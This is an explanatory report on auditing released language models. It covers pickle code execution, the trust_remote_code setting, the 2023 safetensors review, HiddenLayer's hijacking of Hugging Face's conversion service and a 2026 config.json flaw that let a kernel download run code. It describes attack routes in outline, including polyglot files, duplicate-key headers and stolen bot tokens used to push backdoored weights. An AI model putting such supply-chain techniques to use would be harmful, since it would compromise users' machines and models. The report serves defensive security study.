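# Security vulnerabilities found when auditing pretrained language models, and how they differ from model-behaviour problems

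## What a released language model contains, and what an audit can find in it

A pretrained language model is a neural network that an organisation has trained to predict text, so that other people can use it without repeating the training. Many organisations release their models for download as folders of files, which ordinary software has to open before the model can produce text. The company Hugging Face runs the largest public collection of these folders, the Hub. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Hub held around 2.1 million models in January 2026.

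An audit is an organised examination of a model for faults, and a finding is anything the auditor reports, before anyone has classified it. Some findings concern the software around the model, such as a program that runs an attacker's commands when it opens a model file. Others concern the trained network, which may give dangerous or false answers. People often report both as AI security problems, although their causes have little in common. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of which files a released model contains and what happens to each one.

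### The files in a release

Nearly all of the download is weights, the numbers the network learned in training. The files store them in named arrays called tensors. One small tensor in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, holds 768 numbers and takes up 3,072 bytes, or four bytes per number, according to an example file header from Hugging Face. Large models store their weights in several files, called shards, with an index that maps each tensor to its shard. One model in Hugging Face's documentation page *Loading models* has about 29 gigabytes of weights in six files.

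A much smaller file, config.json, records the network's architecture (its general plan), number of layers and vocabulary size. The tokenizer files contain the vocabulary, which is a numbered list of words and word fragments, and the rules for splitting text into those pieces. Models for conversation usually also come with a chat template, a small program that combines the user's and assistant's turns into the single piece of text that the network reads.

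Some releases also include Python code. Siddiq and colleagues attribute this to the growing variety of designs. Early networks used standard layers that a configuration file could fully describe, but a new design feature, such as a new way of encoding word positions, needs code that defines how the calculation uses the weights. Without that code, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. Any file in the folder, whether weights, settings, template or code, is an artefact of the release.

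### From download to first word

The loader is the software that turns these artefacts into a usable model in memory. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for building and running models, is one of the most widely used loaders. The user calls a single function with the name of a model, and the library fetches the files from the Hub or a local folder.

The library reads config.json first. Its model_type field selects the matching configuration class, a piece of code inside the library, from the several hundred listed in Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*. If the field is missing, the library looks for a familiar pattern in the model's name instead. It then uses the configuration to choose a model class, which defines the layers and the arithmetic inside each one.

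The loader uses that class to build the network with random weights. It then reads the trained weights and replaces the random ones, matching them by tensor name. This takes enough memory for two copies of the model, so for large models the library can first build the network with only the shapes of the tensors, and create the actual arrays when it loads the trained weights.

The tokenizer has to come from the same release as the weights, because the network learned each vocabulary entry by its number. *Transformers Cheatsheet* (Balamuta, 2026) describes loading a model and its matching tokenizer from the same checkpoint, meaning one particular set of trained weights. When the user types a question, the chat template adds markers that separate the turns, and the tokenizer converts the result into a list of numbers. The network processes that list in one forward pass and produces a score,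 called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The software picks either the entry with the highest score or one at random, with higher-scoring entries more likely, and the tokenizer converts it back to text as the first word, or part of a word, of the reply. The software then adds the entry's number to the list and repeats the calculation for the next.

Only the forward pass uses what the model learned. Everything before it is file handling, and the files may come from a stranger.

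### trust_remote_code

When a release includes its own Python code, config.json can contain a section named auto_map. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains that this section links the library's general loading commands to classes in the publisher's files. The setting trust_remote_code, which is False by default, is meant to decide whether the library may run those files. If it is True, the library imports the files and runs them on the user's machine. Siddiq and colleagues point out that they run with the same privileges as any other local Python program. They can therefore read the user's documents or open a network connection. Hugging Face advises users to choose True only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. It also suggests fixing the download to one exact revision, because the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, can change the code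 after the user has read it.

Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as their example. Its repository includes a Python file that defines a configuration class, and their sample script loads the model with the setting on. Nothing in that file is malicious, but the user has allowed any code in the repository to run. Transformers now has a built-in configuration class of the same name, which is how an architecture usually stops depending on its publisher's code.

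The setting protects users only if every code path in the loader enforces it. The GitLab Advisory Database lists a flaw in Transformers that bypassed it.

### Pickle and safetensors

Code can also reach the user's machine inside the weight file. For years, developers using PyTorch, the main framework for training neural networks, usually saved weights in pickle, a format built into Python. A program can save almost any Python object in this format and load it later with one command.

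A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order. Python keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that later instructions can use. Most instructions add something simple to the stack, such as a number or a piece of text. GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL import a function by name from the software on the machine and add it to the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. When the list ends, the value on top of the stack is the finished object.

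Legitimate files need these function calls. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor object whose pickle stores the name of a file and an instruction to call the function that reads weights from it. But the format does not limit which function a pickle may name. According to Python's reference page for the *pickle* module, a pickle stores only a function's name, not its code. An attacker therefore cannot put their own function in the file. This gives little protection, because the file can name a built-in Python function that runs any text as a program, and supply the text.

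Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the effect with a harmless file. When opened, the file prints a taunt and then returns the data the recipient expected. An attacker would leave out the taunt, so the user would have a working model and no reason for suspicion. This is arbitrary code execution, which means that someone else can run commands of their choice on the user's machine. The Python page carries the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

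Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but the pickle format is still common. Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hub repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. To reduce the danger, PyTorch offers a restricted loader that carries out a pickle's instructions but calls only functions on a short approved list. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that this loader would become the default from version 2.6. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 219 held at least one model that the restricted loader could not load, and some libraries switch it off so that their models will load.

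Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to contain no instructions. According to the format's manual on Docs.rs, a safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is written in JSON, a common text notation for data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers. A loader reads the header and copies the bytes at the listed positions into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so even an attacker who controls every byte of the file has no way within the format to tell the loader to run a command.

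PyTorch's *Safetensors* concludes that loading such a file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". This is true of the format, but a program that reads it could still contain a mistake, and Hugging Face and two partner organisations had the security firm Trail of Bits review the safetensors library. The protection also covers only the weights, and a release can still include Python code or a chat template. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one.

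### Two findings about one model

Suppose a small company has put a model called Alder on the Hub. An auditor reports that opening Alder's weight file runs a command on the user's computer, and that Alder writes malware when asked.

The first finding exposes a security vulnerability, which is a weakness in software, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) or availability (keeping systems running). This definition follows the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), under which behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Strictly, the weakness is in the software that carries out the file's instructions, and the file is the attack that exploits it. General-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability under the same rules.

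The second finding is a model-behaviour problem, an unwanted pattern in a model's outputs or actions that comes from its trained weights. The software loaded the weights and did the arithmetic correctly, but the model still produced malware. Whether a pattern is unwanted depends on what the model is for. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) includes this condition in its term "flaw", which covers unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. If the publisher had offered Alder as a tool for testing antivirus products, some malware would be within scope, and the auditor would have to argue about the publisher's stated purpose before arguing about the output.

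The two faults also need different repairs. If the company copies Alder's exact weights into a safetensors file and deletes the pickle, opening the model no longer runs a command, but Alder still writes malware. Retraining Alder to refuse would stop the malware, if the training works, but the unchanged software would still run the command in an attacker's next pickle.

### CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure

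CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue that gives each known security vulnerability an identifier, so that people can refer to it unambiguously. Software companies, open-source projects and other bodies authorised by the CVE Program assign the identifiers. People disagree about whether a behaviour problem can ever qualify for one.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions, such as how difficult the attack is and what it damages, and a formula converts the answers into a number. The answers involve judgement, though Cattell and colleagues call the system objective. For example, OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, has two entries from different sources for a 2026 flaw in how Transformers loads LightGlue, an image-matching model. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026)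 lists a score of 7.7, which assumes a difficult attack by someone who already has some access, with no effect on availability. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) lists 9.6, which assumes an easy attack that needs no prior access and can also make the system unavailable.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and giving them time to do so before publishing it. A recent case involves trust_remote_code. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, notified Hugging Face on 4 August 2026 and published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) on 1 September. For one kind of custom file, the library saved the publisher's code to the user's disk before checking whether the user had agreed to it. The library still asked before running the code, but the file stayed on the disk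 even if the user declined. The first version of the note included no statement from Hugging Face and no fix. A later copy changes the range of affected versions from 4.49.0–5.8.1 to 4.57.0–5.16.1, and CERT/CC now lists Hugging Face's release 5.17.0 among the references. Because details in a new advisory can change, an auditor who relies on one should check it again.

### Three activities called "audit"

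An auditor may review the source code of the loader, the surrounding service, or the Python files in a release. This is how someone would find the fault in the CERT/CC note, a file copy made one step too early, since no model file contains any trace of it. Review can also be automated. Siddiq and colleagues ran three code-analysis programs over around 45,000 repositories with custom code. They first worked out which scripts could run during loading, because repositories also contain old scripts and utilities that no loader calls, and counting those would exaggerate the risk. Even then, much of what such programs flag is a "security smell", a pattern that often accompanies vulnerabilities but may be harmless in context. An auditor can learn almost nothing from code about whether Alder will write malware when asked, because that behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers and not on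 any particular line of source.

Scanning artefacts means inspecting a release's files without running them. This works fairly well for pickle, since a program can list a file's instructions, including every function it imports, without executing them. Hugging Face scans each upload this way and highlights suspicious imports, but cautions that the method is not foolproof and that its lists of safe and unsafe functions are a best effort. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past leading scanners, and they also describe a harmless language-analysis model, with over a million downloads, that the Hub's scanner marked as suspicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, on a scanner from the security company JFrog, likewise warns that code inside a weight file is not always malicious. A scan would probably catch Alder's weight file, but it would find nothing wrong with a safetensors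 copy of the same weights and would not detect mistakes in the loader.

Testing behaviour means running the model on prompts or tasks and judging what it does. Of the three, only this can show that Alder writes malware, but a tester learns little from a single example because people expect a trained model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues contrast a report that a spam filter missed one email, which hardly helps the filter's maker, with a report of an easy way to get any email through. A tester therefore varies the wording, repeats the request and counts how often Alder complies, although some outputs are so bad that even one is unacceptable.

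Behaviour tests are a poor way to find faults in the loading software. A model with a malicious pickle can give the same answers as a clean copy, and a tester has to load the weights before sending the first prompt. With Alder, the hidden command has already run on the tester's machine by then.

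## The 2023 security review of the safetensors file format

Hugging Face wanted safetensors to replace pickle as the usual format for model weights. The main argument for the new format was safety, so in 2023 the company commissioned an outside security review of the software that reads it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, joined in commissioning the review. Both release models of their own. The New York firm Trail of Bits carried out the review.

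*EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants examined the library from 20 to 24 March 2023, with access to its source code and documentation. Trail of Bits delivered a draft on 27 March, checked Hugging Face's fixes on 26 April and delivered the final report on 3 May.

### What the consultants looked for

The consultants asked whether an attacker could use the library to run code on another person's machine or to crash programs that load model files (a denial-of-service attack). They also asked whether the library properly checked a file's contents while reading it, and whether its tests included malicious files. Finally, they asked whether the written description of the format was so vague that two programmers could both follow it and still build loaders that interpreted the same file differently.

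Most of the library is in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in languages such as C. The consultants read the code by hand and ran automated tools on it. Clippy and Dylint checked for common Rust mistakes. Semgrep searched the source code for patterns, using rules the consultants wrote, including rules to find places where the library would halt the whole program instead of reporting an error. Other tools checked the library's outside packages against lists of known vulnerabilities, measured how much of the code the existing tests ran, and counted the places where programmers had switched off Rust's memory protection. There were no such places in the core library and only a few in the layer that connects it to Python.

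The consultants also wrote property tests, which check a rule against random inputs instead of checking a single example. The rule was that saving a set of tensors and loading them again should return the same tensors. To make the test pass, the consultants had to assume things that the documentation did not state, such as that no tensor has a dimension of zero. Hugging Face later tried to enforce that assumption and found that real models break it.

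The consultants rated the library "strong" for memory safety and error handling, but "weak" for arithmetic, data handling and documentation. It did too little to check files from untrusted sources.

### The ten findings

The review produced ten findings, of which three were of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. Trail of Bits rated none as high severity, which it reserves for flaws that could affect many users and have serious reputational, legal or financial consequences.

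| Finding | Severity | What Hugging Face did by 26 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The loader accepts data after the last tensor | Medium | Made the loader reject such files |
| 2. The size check can overflow | Medium | Added a check for overflow |
| 3. The loader accepts tensors of size zero | Informational | Changed this, then reversed the change |
| 4. Requests for part of a tensor can go beyond its shape | Low | Added a check against the shape |
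| 5. The tests include too few hostile files | Medium | Added tests and input checks |
| 6. Saving malformed JSON could cause a crash | Informational | Removed the unchecked step |
| 7. The rules for JSON headers are unclear | Low | Improved the documentation |
| 8. The conversion script opens pickle files unsafely | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation step |
| 9. The Python layer does not fix the versions of the packages it needs | Low | Set the versions |
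| 10. The loader accepts NaN and infinite values | Informational | Documented the behaviour |

The findings differ considerably in kind. Finding 5 is a gap in testing and gives an attacker nothing to exploit directly. The existing tests covered 87% of the library's lines, but very few tested the code that handles bad files. Finding 6 is more tentative, because the consultants could not construct an input that caused the crash. They reported it in case a future update to the JSON software made such an input possible.

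### A file that is valid in two formats

A safetensors header gives the start and end position of each tensor. The loader checked that the tensors followed one another without gaps, but did not compare the last end position with the length of the file. If the file was too short, the program crashed when it tried to read the missing numbers, and the loader ignored any extra bytes in a file that was too long.

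Those ignored bytes could be a complete second file. Some formats, such as ZIP, allow unrelated data before their own contents. Unzipping programs look for a ZIP archive's list of contents at the end of the file, so a safetensors file with a ZIP archive added to the end opens correctly as either format. Security researchers call such a file a polyglot. Keras, a neural network framework, stores its models in ZIP archives, so the added archive can be a working model with different weights. Which model loads would then depend on the program that opens the file.

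Dahlgren and colleagues made polyglots that combined safetensors with Keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords, a format for training data. Their report is itself a polyglot, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive containing all four examples.

A polyglot could undermine any audit that assumes one file holds one model. Suppose an auditor tests Alder with a program that reads the safetensors part, and the model refuses to write malware. If the company's product loads the same file as Keras, its customers get a model that nobody has tested. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, would not reveal the switch because both programs read the same file. This would look to customers like a model-behaviour problem, but retraining the tested model would not fix it.

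After the review, Hugging Face changed the loader to refuse any file with data after the last tensor. The consultants had also described a second way to make a polyglot. Many formats begin with a signature, a fixed series of bytes that identifies them, but a safetensors file begins with the length of its header. An attacker can choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature, although the library's limit on header length rules out some matches. The consultants therefore recommended adding a signature and version number to safetensors before more people adopted it, but the format still begins with the header length.

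### Integer overflow in the size check

The loader also checked each tensor's size. It multiplied the number of elements by the number of bytes per element and compared the result with the space between the tensor's start and end positions. This should have exposed any header that gave a false shape.

On a 64-bit machine, the library could store whole numbers only from 0 to 2^64 − 1. A larger result starts again from zero, which is called integer overflow. Rust can check for overflow, but by default it does not do so in release builds, the finished versions of programs that users run.

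The review gives no figures for this finding, but a simple case shows the effect. Take a file whose header lists one tensor of 4-byte numbers, with a shape of 2^62 + 1 elements, and places it between byte 0 and byte 4 of the data. The true size of that tensor would be

4 × (2^62 + 1) = 2^64 + 4 bytes,

or roughly 18 billion gigabytes. The computer drops the 2^64 and keeps the 4. The positions in the header also give a size of 4 bytes, so the two figures agree and the check passes. The library has now accepted a tensor of more than four quintillion elements with room for only one.

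The false shape has no effect until a program requests part of the tensor. The library then uses that shape to calculate where the requested numbers should be, and tries to read past the end of the data. Rust detects this and halts the program, which Rust programmers call a panic. In C, the same mistake might have returned whatever was next in memory, including other people's data. The harm here is to availability, because an attacker could repeatedly crash a service that loads models uploaded by the public. A researcher working on a laptop would lose a few minutes.

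Hugging Face fixed this by checking for overflow during the calculation. Finding 4 was a related mistake, in which a program could request a range outside the tensor's shape and either crash or get the wrong data back. The library now checks the range as well.

### Parsers that disagree about duplicate keys

The JSON header stores each tensor's details under a key, which is the tensor's name. The JSON standard does not specify what a program should do if the same key appears twice. Hugging Face's library uses a parser (a program that reads structured text) called serde, which rejects the file. Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, and buger/jsonparser, a popular parser for Go, keeps the first.

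A header could list every tensor twice, first with the positions of one set of weights and then with the positions of another. A loader built on Python's parser would produce one model from this file, and a loader built on the Go parser would produce the other. An attacker could use the file much like a polyglot, except that both models would be in a single format. The danger was not entirely hypothetical, since an independent Python loader called pysafetensors already accepted duplicate keys without a warning. Hugging Face's own library would refuse to load the file, which may explain the low rating.

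JSON parsers have also differed in how they read very large numbers. Some store every number in a floating-point format that keeps only about 16 significant digits, so they would read 2^62 + 1, from the earlier example, as 2^62.

Dahlgren and colleagues recommended writing a strict specification that forbids duplicate keys and reporting bugs to the makers of loaders that allow them. For a later version of the format, they suggested replacing JSON with a custom binary layout, from which software could generate matching parsers in any language. Hugging Face improved the documentation and kept JSON. That is a reasonable choice for a format already in use, but it is a weaker fix than the one for trailing data, because the new loader rejects trailing data automatically, while a written rule about keys works only if developers of other loaders follow it.

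### NaN, infinity and the limits of the review

The consultants tested the library with randomly generated arrays, checking whether the numbers came back intact. None of this work involved asking a model questions.

Finding 10 was the closest to a model-behaviour problem. The safetensors library did not check for the special values that computers reserve for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), and copied them into memory like any others. NaN is the result of a calculation with no answer, such as zero divided by zero, and almost any calculation that includes NaN also gives NaN. One NaN among a model's weights can therefore spread from layer to layer until every score is NaN, and the software has no sensible way to choose the next word.

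The consultants classed this as informational, and Hugging Face documented it without changing the loader. That response seems reasonable, because a programmer may store minus infinity deliberately, for example to make a network ignore certain positions in a text, and the library cannot distinguish this from a mistake. It also cannot detect whether ordinary numbers will make a model such as Alder write malware.

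### The conversion script

The new format offered no protection against existing pickle files, so publishers had to convert them. The safetensors project included a Python script, convert.py, that loaded a pickle file with PyTorch and saved its tensors in a new safetensors file.

The vulnerability was in the first step, where the script loaded the old file with PyTorch's ordinary loading function and left off weights_only, the setting that turns on the restricted loader. Any command hidden in the old file would run on the machine that did the conversion. The new file would contain no code, as described in the script's documentation, but the documentation did not mention the risk of running the conversion.

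How much this mattered depended on where the script ran. Publishers who convert their own files take little risk because they know what is in them, but a public service that converts anyone's files would be running strangers' code. Dahlgren and colleagues did not know whether Hugging Face had deployed the script on the Hub, or how it was protected there if it had, so they rated the severity as undetermined. In hindsight, asking the client might have settled the question.

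Hugging Face later ran such a conversion service. Its *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends the service as the easiest way to convert a model and says that it runs convert.py. The company also presented the service as a way to protect users. Its *How to use safetensors* says that if a file contains anything bad, the problem will affect the Hub and not the user's computer, and "we're equipped with dealing with it".

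The consultants had suggested a warning in the short term, and in the long term either turning on weights_only or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning that asks users to confirm before continuing, and Trail of Bits marked the finding as resolved. But the warning appears only when someone runs the script by hand, not in the hosted service. A later version of the script adds advice to the warning, telling people who do not trust a file to use Hugging Face's hosted service. That protects the person who asks for the conversion, but sends the most suspicious files to a machine that many people share.

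### HiddenLayer's demonstration

Ten months after Trail of Bits checked the repairs, HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, attacked Hugging Face's safetensors conversion service. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024) describes what the company's researchers tried and where they stopped.

A user typed in the name of a repository, and the service downloaded the pickle file, converted it, and opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or reject. The pull request came from SFconvertbot, an official Hugging Face account. Anyone could ask the service to convert any public repository, including someone else's.

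The researchers started with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and hid a harmless command in its pickle file. They first tried the file on a local copy of the service. The command ran, but the conversion failed because the script compared the sizes of the old and new files and stopped if the difference was too large. The hidden command ran before this check and inside the same program, so the researchers used it to replace the checking function with one that did nothing. The altered file then passed through the real service, which opened a pull request as usual.

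They next had a file contact their own web server from inside the real service. The request arrived, so code in the service could send information out. Using the script, they also found that the service kept SFconvertbot's access token, which works like a password, where any code in the same container (a closed-off environment for running a program) could read it. The researchers could have sent themselves the token, but they say they did not and that they ended the investigation once they had confirmed the flaw.

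HiddenLayer had weaker evidence for its last claim, that an attacker could stay inside the service and tamper with every model that other people converted afterwards. The researchers built a small application on the same Hugging Face hosting system, replaced one of its functions, and found that the replacement was still there after they refreshed the page. The real service probably worked in a similar way, but they did not test the claim on it, and it could have restarted more often than the researchers' application.

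### From a code hole to replaced weights

With SFconvertbot's token, an attacker could have sent pull requests to any repository on the Hub under an official name. Owners had good reason to accept them because the bot appeared to offer a safer copy of their own model. HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by the bot. The only pull request ever accepted for one Google image model, which had more than 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, came from the bot. The researchers found no sign of tampering in that model and reported no case of an attacker using the flaw.

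An owner could not have judged such a request by reading it, because a weight file is a long series of numbers. An attacker might have substituted backdoored weights, so that the model worked normally until its input included a particular trigger. HiddenLayer gives the example of a facial recognition system that lets the wrong person through. A user who wanted to convert a private model had to give the service their own token, and an attacker who stole it could have accessed everything the user could.

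Some users could also receive a converted file before the repository's owner had accepted it. *Make using safetensors files automated*, a change to Transformers, applies when a user requests safetensors weights and the repository has none. The library searches for an open pull request that contains them and loads the file from there. If there is none, it uses the conversion service to create one, then loads the file from that. HiddenLayer does not discuss this feature, but it would have made a hijacked service more dangerous, because it loaded the new file without the owner's approval, which was the only human check.

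The unsafe loading step was a security vulnerability, but it could have harmed users by giving them a model that misbehaves. Auditors normally treat these two kinds of problem separately, but here both would have needed attention. Fixing the vulnerability in the service would not have removed any altered weights that owners had already accepted, and a scan for hidden code would not have found those weights.

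Conversion should not change a model's numbers, so a better check is to load the old and new files on a separate machine, with the restricted loader, and compare the tensors one by one. The later version of the conversion script makes this comparison itself. But a malicious pickle can bypass a check that runs in the program that opens it, as the bypassed size check had shown.

### Hugging Face's response

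HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give the company time to shut down or protect the service, but does not say how long it waited or what answer it received. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024), a news report from the following week, also includes no comment from Hugging Face. HiddenLayer noted that the container kept most of the risk away from Hugging Face's own systems. The danger was to the owners and users of the models.

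The clearest response is that the service's later script sets weights_only to True, as Trail of Bits had recommended in 2023. The exact date of the change is hard to determine, but a user's modified copy of the script, which Hugging Face was hosting by June 2024, already had the setting, so the service may well have changed within four months of the demonstration. PyTorch, which had warned developers of the change since version 2.4, now uses the restricted loader by default, so a programmer who forgets the setting still gets the protection that convert.py lacked.

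### "Safe" and "significant flaws"

The sponsors announced the review in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, but Dahlgren and colleagues write in their summary that the audit "uncovered significant flaws that could impact system confidentiality, integrity, or availability".

The consultants' summary and the sponsors' announcement differ partly because the consultants described the library as they found it in March, while the sponsors made their announcement after the repairs. The sponsors, unlike the consultants, were also asking whether safetensors was safer than pickle. The review supports them on that point, since the consultants found no way for a safetensors file to run code through the library. The problems they found in the loader were crashes and ambiguous files. "Significant" is a strong word for a list of findings with no high ratings,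 and the only example in the consultants' summary is the polyglot.

The headline is still too strong. Two people looked at the code for five days, and Trail of Bits warns against treating its findings as a complete list. EleutherAI acknowledges further down in its announcement that no one can prove the absence of flaws. More seriously, the announcement says the review found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, yet the title of Finding 8 includes the words "vulnerable to arbitrary code execution". The statement is defensible, because the script in Finding 8 is separate from the format and the consultants had not rated the finding's severity. But the announcement does not mention the script, which a publisher with old pickle files would have wanted to know about.

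In the fix review, Dahlgren and colleagues count nine of the ten findings as resolved. The exception concerns zero-sized tensors, which Hugging Face banned and then allowed again because PyTorch and other software produce them. The loader now blocks trailing data, overflow and out-of-range requests. The findings on JSON and NaN were resolved through better documentation, and finding 8 through the warning that the hosted service did not show. Someone who saw only the word "resolved" in April 2023 would have had no reason to check the conversion script again.

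### Adoption by 2026

The announcement set out a plan to install the safetensors library with Transformers and later make the format the default for saving models. Besides being safer, the format let a program read part of a tensor without loading the rest, which helps when several machines share a large model. Hugging Face also claimed that the files loaded around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor.

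Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on the Hub, with "tens of thousands of models" using it. This unexplained figure is surprisingly low, since even 100,000 models would be less than 5% of the Hub's total in January 2026. Hugging Face may be counting only some of the models, but an independent count would be more useful. Pickle was still common when Kellas and colleagues surveyed the Hub in 2025.

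In April 2026 Hugging Face handed the project's name, code and governance to the PyTorch Foundation, according to Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). The PyTorch Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's two main developers still lead the day-to-day work, and existing files load as before. The header is still in JSON, with a limit of 100 megabytes. PyTorch does not yet have built-in support for saving models in safetensors, but Hugging Face says it is working with the PyTorch team to add it.

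## The 2026 Transformers flaw that ran code from a configuration file

Safetensors removed executable instructions from the weight file, but the loader also reads other files, starting with config.json. On 4 June 2026, the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) that let one line of config.json run a stranger's code. The company's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that its researchers found the flaw by tracing everything that arrives from the Hub during an ordinary load and noting where it could influence the program.

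The line is valid JSON and contains no code, only the name of a setting and the name of a repository on the Hub. Three decisions by the library's developers combined to let that repository name trigger code execution, and none was enough by itself.

### How every field reached the library's internal settings

When Transformers reads config.json, it builds a configuration object, a set of named values that the rest of the library uses. It handles some familiar fields, such as the model type and vocabulary size, individually. A loop then copies every remaining field onto the object under whatever name the file gives it.

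Such a loop is convenient because nobody has to edit the loader when a new architecture adds settings. But the same object also holds values meant only for the library's own use. Python programmers mark these values as private by starting their names with an underscore. Python does not enforce this convention, and the loop did not check for the underscore, so anyone who could write a config.json could also set the library's private values.

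### The public attention setting and its private twin

One of those private values, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the step in which the network calculates how much each part of a text should influence the others. Several programs can do this with almost the same result, but they should differ in speed and memory use, so the best choice depends on the user's hardware. Users choose one through a public setting, `attn_implementation`, and the library stores their choice in the private value.

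The developers had evidently thought about this danger. When the library read a configuration file, it used the caller's value for the public setting instead of the file's. It also removed the private value when saving a configuration, but not when reading one, which is when a stranger's file comes in.

### From a repository name to running code

In March 2025, version 4.50.0 of Transformers introduced Hub Kernels. A kernel here is a small program that does one calculation quickly on a particular kind of chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU). The feature lets people publish ready-made kernels on the Hub as Python packages, which an optional library, also named kernels, downloads.

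If the attention setting had the form "owner/name", Transformers treated it as the address of a kernel repository, downloaded the package and imported it, which runs code inside the package. The library did not check a signature, isolate the code or show the user a prompt. Miggo, a security company, puts much of the blame on this step, because the function that validated the address checked only its format, not who owned the repository.

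The attack therefore needed two repositories, one for the model and one for the code. The model repository could contain genuine weights in safetensors format, a standard architecture and no Python files. Scanning the weights for hidden instructions or searching that repository for scripts would have found nothing. Even someone who read config.json might have mistaken the extra line for a performance option.

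### Why trust_remote_code=False did not help

With trust_remote_code left at False, Transformers did not import the Python files that a publisher ships to define a model's architecture. The kernel loader was a newer way for code to reach the user's machine, and its developers had not connected it to this setting, so the library still imported the kernel.

The flaw undermined organisations' policies as well as individual caution. Yotam Perkal, Pluto Security's director of security research, told SiliconANGLE (*Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026) that organisations had spent years building policies on the idea that loading a model is safe when trust_remote_code is disabled. Some companies search their own programs for places where the setting is turned on, but that search would not have flagged a program that loaded a malicious model through this flaw.

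Hugging Face fixed the flaw in two places. The copying loop now skips the private attention value and a similar one for "experts", the specialised sub-networks in some models. The kernel loader now requires trust_remote_code=True for any kernel outside kernels-community, the official collection on the Hub. Pluto Security criticises the first change because a list of forbidden names protects only against dangers that developers have already thought of. A list of permitted names would be safer. The criticism is fair, but the second change matters more because it should stop an unapproved kernel even if somebody finds another way to insert its address.

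### Which versions were vulnerable

According to Pluto Security, an attack worked only if the user had Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x and the optional kernels package installed, and loaded a malicious model. Hub Kernels existed before 4.56.0, but the company traces the exploitable path to a revision called "Clean-up kernel loading and dispatch", which shipped in that version on 29 August 2025. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw 187 days later, on 4 March 2026.

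MITRE's official record, *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), is broader. It lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected and does not mention the kernels package. The GitLab Advisory Database gives the same range, and *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), has the same description.

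The CVE record's range of affected versions is hard to reconcile with its description of the flaw, which involves the library downloading and running kernels. Transformers could not do that before version 4.50.0. Pluto Security's range is more believable because it is based on a specific code change. The difference hardly matters to most users, since the advice is to upgrade either way, but it matters to auditors because a tool that compares version numbers with the CVE record will report the vulnerability on machines that never had it.

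The severity is also disputed. Pluto Security proposed a critical score of 9.6, and Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8, which is rated high. The description in the record still begins with the word "critical". The published score treats the attack as local, a common choice when the victim has to open a downloaded file. Changing only that setting to "network" would give 8.8 under the CVSS formula. Both scores assume complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so this part of the disagreement is only about how the attack reaches the victim.

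### A quick repair and a late warning

Pluto Security sent its report on 23 February 2026 to huntr, a platform that collects and rewards reports of flaws in AI software. An automated system there closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024. The researchers then filed a private report through GitHub, where Hugging Face develops the library. A maintainer proposed a fix on 2 March, and the corrected version came out two days later.

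Users had little chance of understanding the flaw from the release notes. Hugging Face's notes for version 5.3.0, copied in overctrl's *release notes* (2026), mention "a security vulnerability" in a sentence about several kernel fixes. They give no severity or CVE identifier and do not link the problem to trust_remote_code. The CVE record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the release.

Meanwhile, the repair was public under the title "Fix kernels security issue". An attacker could find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, but a company that upgrades only for serious security problems had no obvious reason to hurry. Hugging Face's engineers deserve credit for repairing the flaw quickly, but coordinated disclosure also includes telling users when to act, and users learned this almost three months late.

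### What 232 million downloads can show

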